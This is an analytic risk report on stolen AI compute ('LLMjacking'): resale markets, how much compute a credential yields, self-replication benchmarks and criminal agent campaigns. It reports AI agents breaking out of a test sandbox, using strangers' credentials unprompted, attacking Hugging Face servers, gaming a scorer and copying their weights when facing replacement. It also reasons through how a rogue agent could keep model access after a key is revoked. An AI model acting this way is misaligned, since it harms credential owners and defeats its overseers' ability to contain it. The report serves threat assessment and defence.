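Other intruders used the compute themselves. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case from Google's report of 8 September 2026 in which an intruder stole a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder used the token to get into the victim's Google Cloud account, switched on Google's Gemini service for businesses, installed LiteLLM and software for running AI agents, and opened the system to outside access.

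The same intruder used the victim's name to request a larger quota of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs, and ran several large machines with 48 virtual processors each. ITmedia does not report whether Google Cloud granted the GPU request. Even so, this case matters more to an assessor than most of the token thefts, because the intruder used an already verified account to request the hardware needed to run model weights.

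Ticong (2026) writes in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that Google suspects a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, of running AI models inside cloud systems it had already breached. The group has previously targeted medical, academic and military research organisations in North America. Running the models on a victim's machines gave it free computing power and kept its prompts away from AI developers, who might have noticed what it was doing. The attribution to UNC6508 is less certain than the fact that somebody was running the models.

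TechRadar describes another case from the November report, in which an intruder ran AI agents on a victim's infrastructure and offered several companies' models to outsiders under their own brand. One program in the system sent instructions to a model elsewhere, let the model work out what to do, and ran the resulting commands on the victim's machine. This is technically close to a rogue agent running on stolen compute, but a person had broken in and set it up, and nothing in Google's account suggests that the agent obtained any of the access itself.

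Thieves have put stolen access to more serious uses since 2024, at least in the cases that investigators choose to publish. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that it took about 24 months for those uses to go from homework to an offensive tool. Her example was the tool that ran on somebody's open Ollama server, which Sysdig saw its makers testing but not using on another victim. Role-play may still make up most of the traffic, but no one has published a breakdown of prompts for 2026 comparable to Sysdig's for 2024.

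### What buyers pay and what they receive

Google describes the cost of advanced models and powerful hardware as "one of the primary barriers" to criminals' use of AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Stolen access lowers that barrier. ITmedia reports that the numbers of both buyers and sellers of AI accounts rose sharply on the underground forums Google watches, and that the average price of an account more than doubled during 2026. Buyers wanted accounts for Claude, Gemini and coding agents such as Devin. Collier said that personal accounts fetch little on these forums, but company accounts are worth paying for.

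Stolen credentials are also plentiful. Google found one criminal server whose operator was sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Google did not say how many of them gave access to an AI model.

Subscriptions to a mixer can be cheap even while accounts become more expensive, because one company account can serve many subscribers. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that Google's researchers found underground sellers offering models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* covers resellers who offer Claude to customers in China. *Dark Token Economy*, by SOCRadar, which sells threat monitoring, describes the same sort of proxy service more generally.

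| Market | What it sells | Price against the legitimate one | Where the access comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop in Operation Bizarre Bazaar (Cohen and Fogel) | Models from more than 30 providers | 40–60% lower | Largely open servers, according to Pillar |
| Jet Night (Help Net Security) | An unlimited monthly plan | About $60, against $100–250 | Stolen API keys, at least in part |
| Underground sellers (LB.ua) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Up to 97% lower | Stolen logins |
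| Chinese grey market (Tom's Hardware) | Claude | About 90% lower | Proxy networks |
| Unauthorised proxies (SOCRadar) | Claude, GPT and Gemini | Up to 90% lower | Fraudulent or pooled accounts |

The largest discounts are sellers' best offers, not typical prices. They also come from markets that sell access obtained through both theft and other kinds of abuse, so they do not reliably show what a stolen credential sells for.

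SOCRadar says that these proxies secretly replace the requested model with a cheaper one in nearly half of all calls. If so, part of the discount comes from defrauding the customer. The sellers can also record everything that passes through the proxies. In the investigation behind the Tom's Hardware article, several Chinese developers said that cheap access is a way to attract customers and that the records are the real business. Logs from a coding agent contain the model's reasoning, the code it was given and a person's corrections, which other developers can use to train competing models.

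LB.ua reports that some sellers promise a free new set of credentials if the AI developer blocks the original account. This suggests that sellers expect to lose accounts regularly and have enough in stock to replace them. Nobody has published a test of whether they keep the promise.

### Buying stolen access instead of stealing it

A rogue agent could buy model access from somebody who had already found a working credential, tested it and competed with the other thieves who had found it. At Jet Night's price, a month would cost about as much as a cheap mobile phone contract, and the seller has no reason to ask who the customer is or what it wants the model for.

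The agent would still need money in a form that the seller accepts. The shop in Operation Bizarre Bazaar took cryptocurrency, which a program can hold and send without a bank account. Unless the agent's task already involved a cryptocurrency wallet, it would first have to earn or steal some. The agent would also need a way to reach the seller. Telegram requires a phone number from new users, so an agent without a phone could face one of the obstacles it would face when signing up for AWS, unless it could use somebody else's Telegram account.

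A subscription might not suit an agent well. Sellers price "unlimited" plans for people, and a program that sends requests all day would use much more than most people do, so a seller might limit it or cut it off. If the seller swapped in a weaker model, the agent could start failing at tasks it had managed before. The agent would also be sending its plans, and perhaps any passwords it was using, through a criminal's computer. The criminal could sell them, blackmail the agent's developer with them, or use them to take over whatever the agent controlled.

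The guarantee of replacement would matter more to an agent than the discount. An agent that steals one key loses its model when the owner revokes that key, and without a model it may be unable to look for another key. A mixer holds keys from many victims and can switch a customer to the next one, so the agent's access could outlast any single key. A victim who revoked a key would then protect its own account but interrupt the agent only briefly. Stopping the agent would require shutting down the mixer or recognising the agent's requests as they moved between accounts.

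The shops and mixers in these reports sell access to models, not GPU machines, so an agent that wanted to run its own weights would have to find a different kind of seller or break into an account itself. None of the reports describes an AI agent buying access on its own initiative. However, investigators who see only a stream of varied requests from one stolen account would be unlikely to notice if one of a mixer's customers was an AI agent.

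## Working out how much compute one stolen credential yields

What a mixer can sell, or an agent can take directly, depends on how much compute each stolen credential gives before it stops working. The maximum is:

*yield = rate of use allowed × credential lifetime*

The yield is measured in tokens, dollars or GPU-hours, depending on whether the rate is given in tokens a minute, dollars a day or GPUs running at once. At 500,000 tokens a minute, a key that works for one day yields up to 720 million tokens.

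Actual use is often lower. A thief may have little to run, or the account's owner may be using part of the same quota. A limit on total spending can also end the theft early. If an account has $100 of prepaid credit left and no card behind it, the thief can get at most $100 of compute.

The rate and the lifetime also affect each other, because heavy use runs up a large bill, which attracts attention. The fastest spending in any published case was about $125,000 an hour, and the longest lifetime with a known bill was three weeks. Multiplying them gives $63 million, but the largest bills on record are about $1 million. An assessor should therefore take both numbers from the same case.

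### What limits the rate

A credential's permissions determine which services its holder can use. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, sorts its own API keys by how much harm their loss could cause. The key thieves stole from it in March 2026 gave access only to models on sale to the public. Other METR keys give access to unreleased models, to reasoning that developers normally hide, or to models without their usual safeguards. A thief with one of those keys might get no more tokens, but could use them for tasks a public model would refuse.

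Some permissions let the holder change the other limits, so those in force on the day of the theft may not last. According to Unit 42, thieves who take over a privileged developer account can create new API keys, switch on models, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts.

Most providers also set a rate limit, a cap on the requests or tokens they accept in a short period, often a minute. The 2024 quota for Claude 2 was a rate limit that applied to each region separately, so a thief who used four regions could get four times as much. Other rate limits apply to a single user or service account. TechRadar quotes Google on an intruder who got past a victim's rate limits, so an assessor needs to know the limits on both the whole account and the stolen credential.

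Spending limits would cap the loss, but many accounts have none. Unit 42 says many providers let an account use any number of tokens and add up the charges later, to avoid interrupting customers' work. METR had no way to set a spending limit on the stolen key. The developer had given METR its credits for free, so METR also had no bill to keep down. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. An alert may shorten the credential lifetime if somebody reads it, but it doesn't slow a thief down.

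Finally, the provider must have chips available, because it does not normally hold an account's whole quota in reserve. When demand is high, requests to a hosted model may slow down or fail, and a customer with enough GPU quota may still be unable to start a machine.

### What the known thefts cost

Sysdig calculated the oldest figure, $46,080 a day, in May 2024 by assuming that a thief used the full Claude 2 quota in four regions, all day, with equal numbers of tokens sent and received. At an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, that costs $8 a minute in each region. Received tokens cost three times as much as sent ones, so an agent that sent ten tokens for each one it received would cost about $27,000 a day at the same quota. According to CyberInsider, later in 2024 Sysdig put the possible cost at over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model.

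Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that somebody used a small Mexican development company's Google Cloud key to run Gemini's text and image models for about two days in February 2026. The charges came to $82,314.44, while the company normally spent about $180 a month. The amount is self-reported, and one of the developers posted it on Reddit. The developers deleted the keys and disabled access to Gemini, and in early March they were still asking Google to reduce the bill.

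The thieves who stole METR's key used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, until METR recognised that the extra use was not its own and replaced the key. METR's figure is the better documented of the two, because an outside security company checked METR's findings and found no sign that the thieves had taken anything else.

Smaller cases mostly get brief mentions. Okta mentions a software architect's $25,000 bill, and TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'* is about a leaked Google key.

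| Case | Money | Time | How access ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 at full quota, 2024 (Sysdig) | $46,080 a day | A calculated maximum | No actual bill |
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 (CyberInsider) | Over $100,000 a day | A possible cost | No actual bill given |
| Mexican developers, February 2026 (Tech Newsday) | $82,314 | About 48 hours | Owners deleted the keys and disabled Gemini |
| METR, March 2026 (METR) | About $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks | METR replaced the key |
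| Supplier to Jet Night, 2026 (Help Net Security) | Nearly $1 million | Under eight hours | Not reported |
| UNC6993, 2026 (TechRadar) | Over $100,000 | "Quickly" | Not reported |
| Keys used by resellers (Unit 42) | Nearly $1 million | Not reported | Victims discovered and contained the theft |
| Software architect (Okta) | $25,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Solo developer (TechRadar) | $15,000 | Not reported | Not reported |

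Some rows may describe the same theft. Google, Unit 42 and Okta each mention an unnamed victim who lost nearly $1 million. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google as saying it has seen charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million "before access was revoked", which may include the Jet Night case. TechRadar claims that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but the passages it quotes from Google don't support this.

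The Jet Night and METR thefts had totals of the same order of magnitude, but the first lasted hours and the second lasted weeks, so the thief supplying Jet Night spent roughly a hundred times faster than METR's thieves. For a reseller with many customers waiting, the fast theft is at least as good as the slow one. An agent that needs a model every day would do much better with METR's key, because it cannot store unused tokens for later.

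The victim's size was a poor guide to the thieves' rate of spending. The Mexican company's account allowed over $41,000 of use a day, more than the average in the METR theft, even though METR regularly runs very large tests. Part of the company's bill was for images, so the two sums do not represent the same amount of text. But the effective limit, if any, on the account of a customer that spends $6 a day may be far higher than that.

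The number of calls is a poor measure of compute because the cost per call varies widely. The Jet Night supplier made more than 500,000 calls at nearly $2 each, while Unit 42 says resellers can make tens of millions of calls a day for hundreds of thousands of dollars, or about a cent each. The $2 calls probably involved very long texts, expensive models or both.

These cases are biased toward large losses. Victims call in Google's or Unit 42's investigators after a serious loss, and a developer is far more likely to tell reporters about an $82,000 bill than an $80 one. The theft of a key with a $20 limit may go unreported. Okta says that some AI providers detect the abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards, and thefts stopped this way leave smaller bills. The typical stolen key probably yields much less than any of the actual bills in the table, though nobody has measured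 how much less.

The lifetimes may be biased in the other direction, because each known case was reported only after somebody noticed it. If a thief uses a small amount of compute on a large company's account, the company may pay for it for months without noticing, and the theft never enters the record. A rogue agent could well have modest needs, so its situation may resemble these missing cases more than the ones in the table.

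### How many agents one key could run

METR's loss averages about $28,600 a day. To estimate how many agents that could pay for, suppose one agent calls a model 50 times an hour, each time sending 20,000 tokens (its instructions, notes and recent history) and receiving 2,000 in reply. That agent would use 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens an hour.

Suppose also that the model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The agent would then cost $4 an hour for input and $2 an hour for output, a total of $6 an hour or $144 a day. METR's key would have supported about 200 such agents for three weeks.

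The prices are round numbers chosen for the example, and an assessor should replace them with the current price of the model used. Caching also changes the result, because an agent repeats most of its history in every request and some providers charge less for text they have recently processed. The table assumes that, with caching, 90% of the input is repeated and costs a tenth of the normal price.

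| Assumption changed | Cost of one agent per day | Agents on $28,600 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $144 | About 200 |
| A quarter of the tokens | $36 | About 800 |
| Five times the tokens | $720 | About 40 |
| Caching | $66 | About 430 |
| Five times the tokens, with caching | $331 | About 85 |
| A model at a tenth of the price | $14.40 | About 2,000 |
| A model at five times the price | $720 | About 40 |

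One stolen credential could run from about 40 to about 2,000 agents, depending mostly on the model's price and how much text each agent sends. If the cheaper model is also weaker, 2,000 agents running on it may get less done than 200 on a better model. All of these estimates are based on what the thieves who used METR's key spent. The key may have allowed more, but METR has not said what its rate limit was.

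Quotas allow an estimate that doesn't depend on prices. In 2024, the default Claude 2 quota came to 120 million tokens an hour across four regions. At 1.1 million tokens an hour per agent, that could have supplied about 109 agents, though Claude 2 was much weaker than the models on sale in 2026.

Under the original assumptions, the Mexican company's key would have supported about 285 agents for two days, and the access that supplied Jet Night would have supported about 20,000 agents for eight hours. Google refers to stolen keys, in the plural, so the second figure may come from several credentials belonging to one victim.

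The rate at which a credential can be used rarely limits a single agent. An agent that spends $144 a day would take more than 11 years to use up $600,000, so its yield from a key like METR's would depend almost entirely on how soon the owner replaced it. Assessors should therefore look mainly at credential lifetimes when considering one escaped agent, and also at quotas and rate limits if the agent might run many copies of itself.

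How long a stolen credential lasts also depends on the victim's normal spending. One agent at $144 a day would have multiplied the Mexican company's daily spending by about 25. At a company that spends $1 million a month on models, the same agent would add less than half a percent. Detection also depends on monitoring. METR's thieves used as much as 200 agents would and still kept access for three weeks.

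### What it takes to rent GPUs on a stolen account

To run its own weights, an agent needs enough GPU memory to hold them. Some of the largest models with published weights have about a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and cloud companies commonly rent these chips in servers of eight.

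| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | H100 chips needed to hold them | Servers of eight | Cost per hour at $5 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 | $80 |
| Half a byte | 500 GB | 7 | 1 | $40 |

The price of $5 per chip per hour is also an assumption. Prices vary a lot between providers, and at $2 per chip the smaller setup would cost $16 an hour. Both setups leave some memory for the requests in progress.

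On these figures, one server costs $960 a day, as much as model access for about seven agents. A server can work on many requests at once, so if it can serve more than seven agents at an acceptable speed, the same stolen money runs more agents when spent on GPUs. Seven agents would need about 200 tokens a second in total, which one server could probably produce easily. METR's $28,600 a day would pay for about 30 servers, or 240 chips.

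Quotas make that much hardware hard to reach. A new AWS account may have no GPU quota, and 30 large servers with 192 virtual processors each would need a quota of 5,760 virtual processors. Google Cloud sets GPU quotas by region and chip model, and Azure sets them by region and machine family. On both, the starting quota can depend on the account's type and history.

A thief inherits the victim's quota rather than a new account's. That quota may be hundreds of GPUs if the victim is a company that trains its own models, or zero if it has never used a GPU. A customer with years of paid bills is also more likely than a new one to get an increase, so a stolen account can yield more compute than its current quota allows.

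Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to use that advantage. According to ITmedia, the intruder used a developer's GitHub token to enter a victim's Google Cloud account, then created a service account with broad editing rights and copied its key elsewhere. The intruder then searched the victim's database tables for more credentials and set up a system that supplied the victim's data to a model.

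The intruder then requested more RTX 6000 GPUs through an API and ran the 48-processor machines. The order of events suggests that Google Cloud granted the request, and it sells a machine of that size with one RTX 6000-class chip. But the machines may have had no GPUs, and ITmedia doesn't report the bill or the running time, so the yield is unknown.

Even if each machine had one of these chips, none could have held the trillion-parameter model alone. The newest version has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed weights would need six chips. One chip is enough for a much smaller model, which may be all that some agents need.

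Renting GPUs takes longer to set up than using a provider's model. With a working API key, an agent can send its first request at once. Going by TU Delft's experience, a GPU quota increase can take most of a working day, and the provider may refuse it or have no chips free. Downloading 500 gigabytes of weights at one gigabit a second takes a little over an hour. The agent then has to install the software that runs the model and get it working across eight chips.

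This route is also easier to notice, at least on an account that does not normally use GPUs. The provider receives the quota request and can ask what the capacity is for. Each new machine appears in the account's list of resources and adds to the bill every hour, even when idle. Token use, by contrast, may only increase a charge the owner already expects. In the September case the intruder also created an account, a public service and new firewall rules, which an owner can look for. One more server would be much harder to pick out on the account of a company that runs hundreds of GPUs.

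## Testing whether AI agents can find and use credentials unaided

People carried out or set up every theft described so far. To judge what a rogue agent could do by itself, an assessor has to keep three questions apart:

- Can an agent find and use credentials when somebody tells it to?
- Does it do so when nobody has told it to?
- Does it do so to keep itself running?

A test in which researchers tell an agent to break into a machine measures only whether the agent can do it. An agent that takes a key without being told to, in order to finish its assigned job, has acted on its own initiative, but this is no evidence that it would steal to avoid a shutdown.

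### What RepliBench measured

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing "know your customer" checks, which financial services use to identify customers.

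RepliBench has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new hardware, and staying there. Each task is separate, so no model had to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in the original 2025 tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task.

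Passing a model on a task if any of its ten attempts succeeds is generous. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts will pass about half of its tasks. That standard may be fair for work an agent can repeat unnoticed, but not where one failed attempt could raise an alarm.

The original RepliBench paper also reported that models struggled with identity checks. A stolen credential lets an agent skip them.

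The institute later published results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best on simplified versions of obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on that compute and keeping access to it. This is consistent with the trouble over identity checks if models found it hard to open an account but easy to start machines once they had one. In that case, a stolen access key would let an agent skip the harder step.

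In 2025, the institute thought models were unlikely to manage all this in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. Its figures cover only models released by October 2025, so they probably understate what late-2026 models can do.

### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a test that combined the steps. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a web server, find the login credentials stored on it, and use them to install a copy of an AI model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

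The researchers built every server themselves. Each had GPUs, one security hole that was easy to exploit, and no defences. The Qwen models, which have published weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. This took the same work but was not self-replication in the strict sense.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Found the login credentials | Produced a working copy |
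|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 46 (98%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 10 (40%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 34 (72%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 27 (87%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |

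Newer models improved most at installing a copy of a model. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 found the credentials every time but almost never got a model running afterwards. Opus 4.6 usually did both. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it did not refuse.

An agent that needs only model access can stop once it has found a credential, and the models of mid-2025 could already do that much of LLMjacking on these test machines. However, a password on a badly built practice server is much easier to find than a working API key, and real web applications rarely store logins where the test servers did.

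The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 15% and 72%. Refusals were inconsistent and depended partly on how the researchers described the task, so defenders can't rely on them.

In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the copies then copied themselves to Finland and then India. The three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers had rented all four machines and told the agent where to find the next one.

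Palisade therefore did not test theft from a cloud account, and no agent had to deal with a quota, a bill or an owner who might notice the extra use. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding GPU servers that are reachable and easy to break into. A stolen cloud credential with the right permissions could remove this obstacle by letting an agent start its own GPU machine.

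The study also lowers the hardware requirement that assessors should assume. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one Nvidia A100 GPU, which Air and colleagues price at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A trillion-parameter model would need at least seven H100s. Many more stolen accounts will have quota for one GPU than for seven or more, although a model that fits on one GPU is likely to be less capable.

### Agents that criminals sent to collect keys

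Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence that agents can steal credentials comes from criminals who use them to do it. Google described one such case in its September 2026 threat report. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant investigators traced the theft to an attacker who was apparently seeking money and had first broken into a company's cloud systems.

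Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to build a team of agents inside a victim's cloud and gave them written instructions for each stage. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials and fixed technical problems without human intervention. According to the article, planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

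So the agents could harvest credentials unaided, but a person had broken into the cloud account and chosen the goal. The figure of "thousands of credentials" also doesn't measure compute, because many of them, as with the leaked keys on GitHub, may have been useless to an agent that needs a model. The 23,800 secrets that Google found on a server are from a separate case, not this campaign.

Amazon reported a campaign in November 2026 that came closer to agents running on stolen compute. The attackers used Artex, an open-source tool in which AI agents test systems for security holes. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents looked for exposed AI applications, took API keys from them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys for the model requests they needed to find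 more keys, which Amazon called a "self-sustaining operation".

Like a mixer's stock of keys, the pool would keep the agents working after an owner revoked any one key. To stop them, defenders would have to revoke keys faster than the agents found new ones, or find and shut down the machines that ran the agents' programs.

Amazon's evidence is unusual because much of it comes from the agents' own notes. The agents included these notes on earlier work in requests they sent to decoy servers that looked like model services. An agent's notes can be wrong, and Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that Amazon could not verify every outcome in them. The notes named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them, so the notes are better evidence of how the operation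 worked than of how much it stole.

People directed this campaign too. They told the agents which countries to work through and in what order, and had them grade each credential by what it gave access to. In another Artex campaign, the attackers used faked live video to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. If such methods work, the checks that models struggled with in 2025 may now be a weaker barrier to an agent, even one without a stolen credential.

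The security company Symantec published a similar discovery on 21 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that looks for AI models anyone can reach and uses them to plan its break-ins. During the summer, the tool sent its complete instructions to a Symantec decoy, which it treated as a working model.

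The instructions listed about 74 tools and included a "Skynet" mode. In this mode, the agent was to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking for human approval, looking for new targets, stealing databases and credentials, and installing cryptocurrency miners. Symantec thought the tools for finding more leaked keys and open servers were included so that each theft could supply the resources for the next.

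Such an agent would need roughly $12,000 of compute for a run of 100,000 steps, if each step is one 12-cent model request at the size and prices assumed in the METR example. The $600,000 taken through METR's stolen key would have paid for 50 such runs.

Nobody knows how well the tool works. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the decoy did not carry out any of the attacks, so Symantec saw what the agent's makers wanted it to do but not what it achieved. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec gave no number of successful victims. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests over the whole period, but these came from tens of thousands of addresses and do not measure Skynet's activity.

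People wrote Skynet's instructions and meant it to follow them, so it was not a rogue agent, despite TechRadar's headline. It could become one if its operators lost the ability to stop it, even if its behaviour stayed the same. An agent told to keep finding keys might then keep running at other people's expense until it reached its step limit or ran out of working keys.

Amazon and Symantec both discovered these agents because the agents mistook a decoy for a free model. An agent that relies on a stranger's server for its model has to send its instructions there, which gives defenders a way to learn its plans.

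### Exposed credentials in the OpenAI incident

The best evidence that agents use credentials without instructions comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

Agents had already used other people's credentials in May. On 13 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not find. It had limited permission to use the internet, and it searched for the file using a publicly exposed Hugging Face token, a credential that lets a program act for a user of the site. On 26 May agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository, and one agent used a token to set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's hosting service.

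The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security holes. They had no approved internet access but reached the internet through flaws in a server that supplied their software packages. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could change material on the site, then shared the credentials on a message board the agents had improvised.

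Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers. They also took more credentials from those systems and downloaded private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

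The table shows what compute the agents gained from each kind of outside access that OpenAI describes.

| Access | How the agents got in | What they gained | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face users' accounts, May | Publicly exposed tokens | A repository and a hosted web proxy | A small amount of ordinary hosting |
| Hugging Face users' accounts, July | Publicly exposed credentials, including the 14 found on 10 July | Permission to add and change material | None described from the accounts themselves |
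| A user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | A publicly exposed credential | A place to keep files, credentials and attack programs | Storage only |
| An application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | An open endpoint and a security hole, with no credential | Control of the customer's container, a closed-off environment for running programs | Ordinary computing, used to launch attacks and relay traffic |
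| Hugging Face's production servers | Security holes and credentials taken during the attack | The ability to run code, and administrator-level access to some systems | Potentially a lot, used mainly to reach data and more credentials |

Apart from Hugging Face, the Organization 1 account is the main outside example of an exposed credential that helped the agents. They used it from 9 to 13 July. It gave them storage, but OpenAI does not mention any processing power.

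The agents got more computing from the Modal customer's application than from that account. The application accepted requests without a login, so like other open servers it does not belong in a count of stolen credentials. The agents then broke into the container behind it. Modal said the agents did not compromise its own platform.

The agents also used the Modal container to query other companies' services with exposed credentials. OpenAI does not describe any of these services as a model service or say that agents gained GPU machines through any of the accounts, so the direct yield, in the previous section's sense, was close to zero.

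The agents sent commands to outside machines, but the models that produced those commands stayed on OpenAI's hardware, and OpenAI describes no model running elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents without finding every account they had used. It ended the active ExploitGym tests on 20 July. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down the work involving this family of internal models, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

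OpenAI was already paying for the model the agents ran on, so they had no need to steal model access. The incident therefore shows that agents will use exposed credentials to reach files and systems, but it cannot show whether they would use an exposed API key to get model access for themselves.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test gained administrator control over a group of machines in OpenAI's own cloud, along with tokens for its cloud identity service. OpenAI says the agents used this access to create load balancers, which direct network traffic, and does not report that they used it to start another model. Even so, an agent running inside an AI developer may find the developer's own credentials more useful than keys from GitHub, because the developer's cloud accounts are likely to have much larger quotas.

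### A warning or a failure of containment

The incident can be read as a warning about capable agents. Nobody told them to use other people's credentials. They found credentials, checked what access these gave, passed them to other agents and combined them with previously unknown security holes. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access in several. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

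An internal research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also used exposed credentials at both Hugging Face and Organization 1. These agents had fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

The other interpretation is that OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks in a poorly isolated environment. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had trained the main model to be persistent. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around a restriction instead of solving the problem.

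OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. In May, its staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. An alert on 27 June led to an investigation, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue.

On this reading, the agents were still doing their assigned task, but by cheating. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Under either description, the agents were trying to get a passing score rather than find somewhere else to run.

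OpenAI has a reason to prefer the explanation based on unusual conditions, since it implies that customers are safe. In its early experiments, the model's tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. But METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and at that scale even a rare behaviour can occur several times.

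METR's account is more independent, though its investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information. METR says the removed information was not important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The two readings are compatible. Poor containment explains how the July agents reached the internet, and the impossible tasks help explain why they kept trying. Neither fully explains why agents that found a stranger's credential used it. The smaller 13 May case is harder to dismiss than the July one, because that agent was looking for a scientific file, had been allowed limited internet access, and still used somebody else's token. Many companies give their own agents hard tasks and internet access.

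An assessor can conclude from these runs that agents already use exposed credentials unprompted in some conditions, but can't estimate how often they do so in ordinary use, because researchers studied these runs after something had gone wrong. The most relevant comparison would be a count of agents that found a working credential and did not use it.

### Would an agent steal compute to keep running?

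The evidence that agents would steal to keep themselves running is much weaker. The OpenAI agents created lasting access to some systems, including an administrator account and a program that fetched new commands every five seconds. These preserved access to the systems they were attacking but did not keep any agent's model running. METR also found that some agents took part in experiments that risked failure on their own tasks to gain information for other agents.

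The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously in its tests by late 2025. Researchers have produced such attempts by creating a particular situation. Air and colleagues summarise three examples:

- Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that over half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure, when they had access to a cluster of machines.
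- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.
- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

These results make it hard to claim that a model would never act to preserve itself. But the researchers set up the threat, and the models could respond to it without first finding a stranger's credential, so the experiments leave out much of what a rogue agent would have to do.

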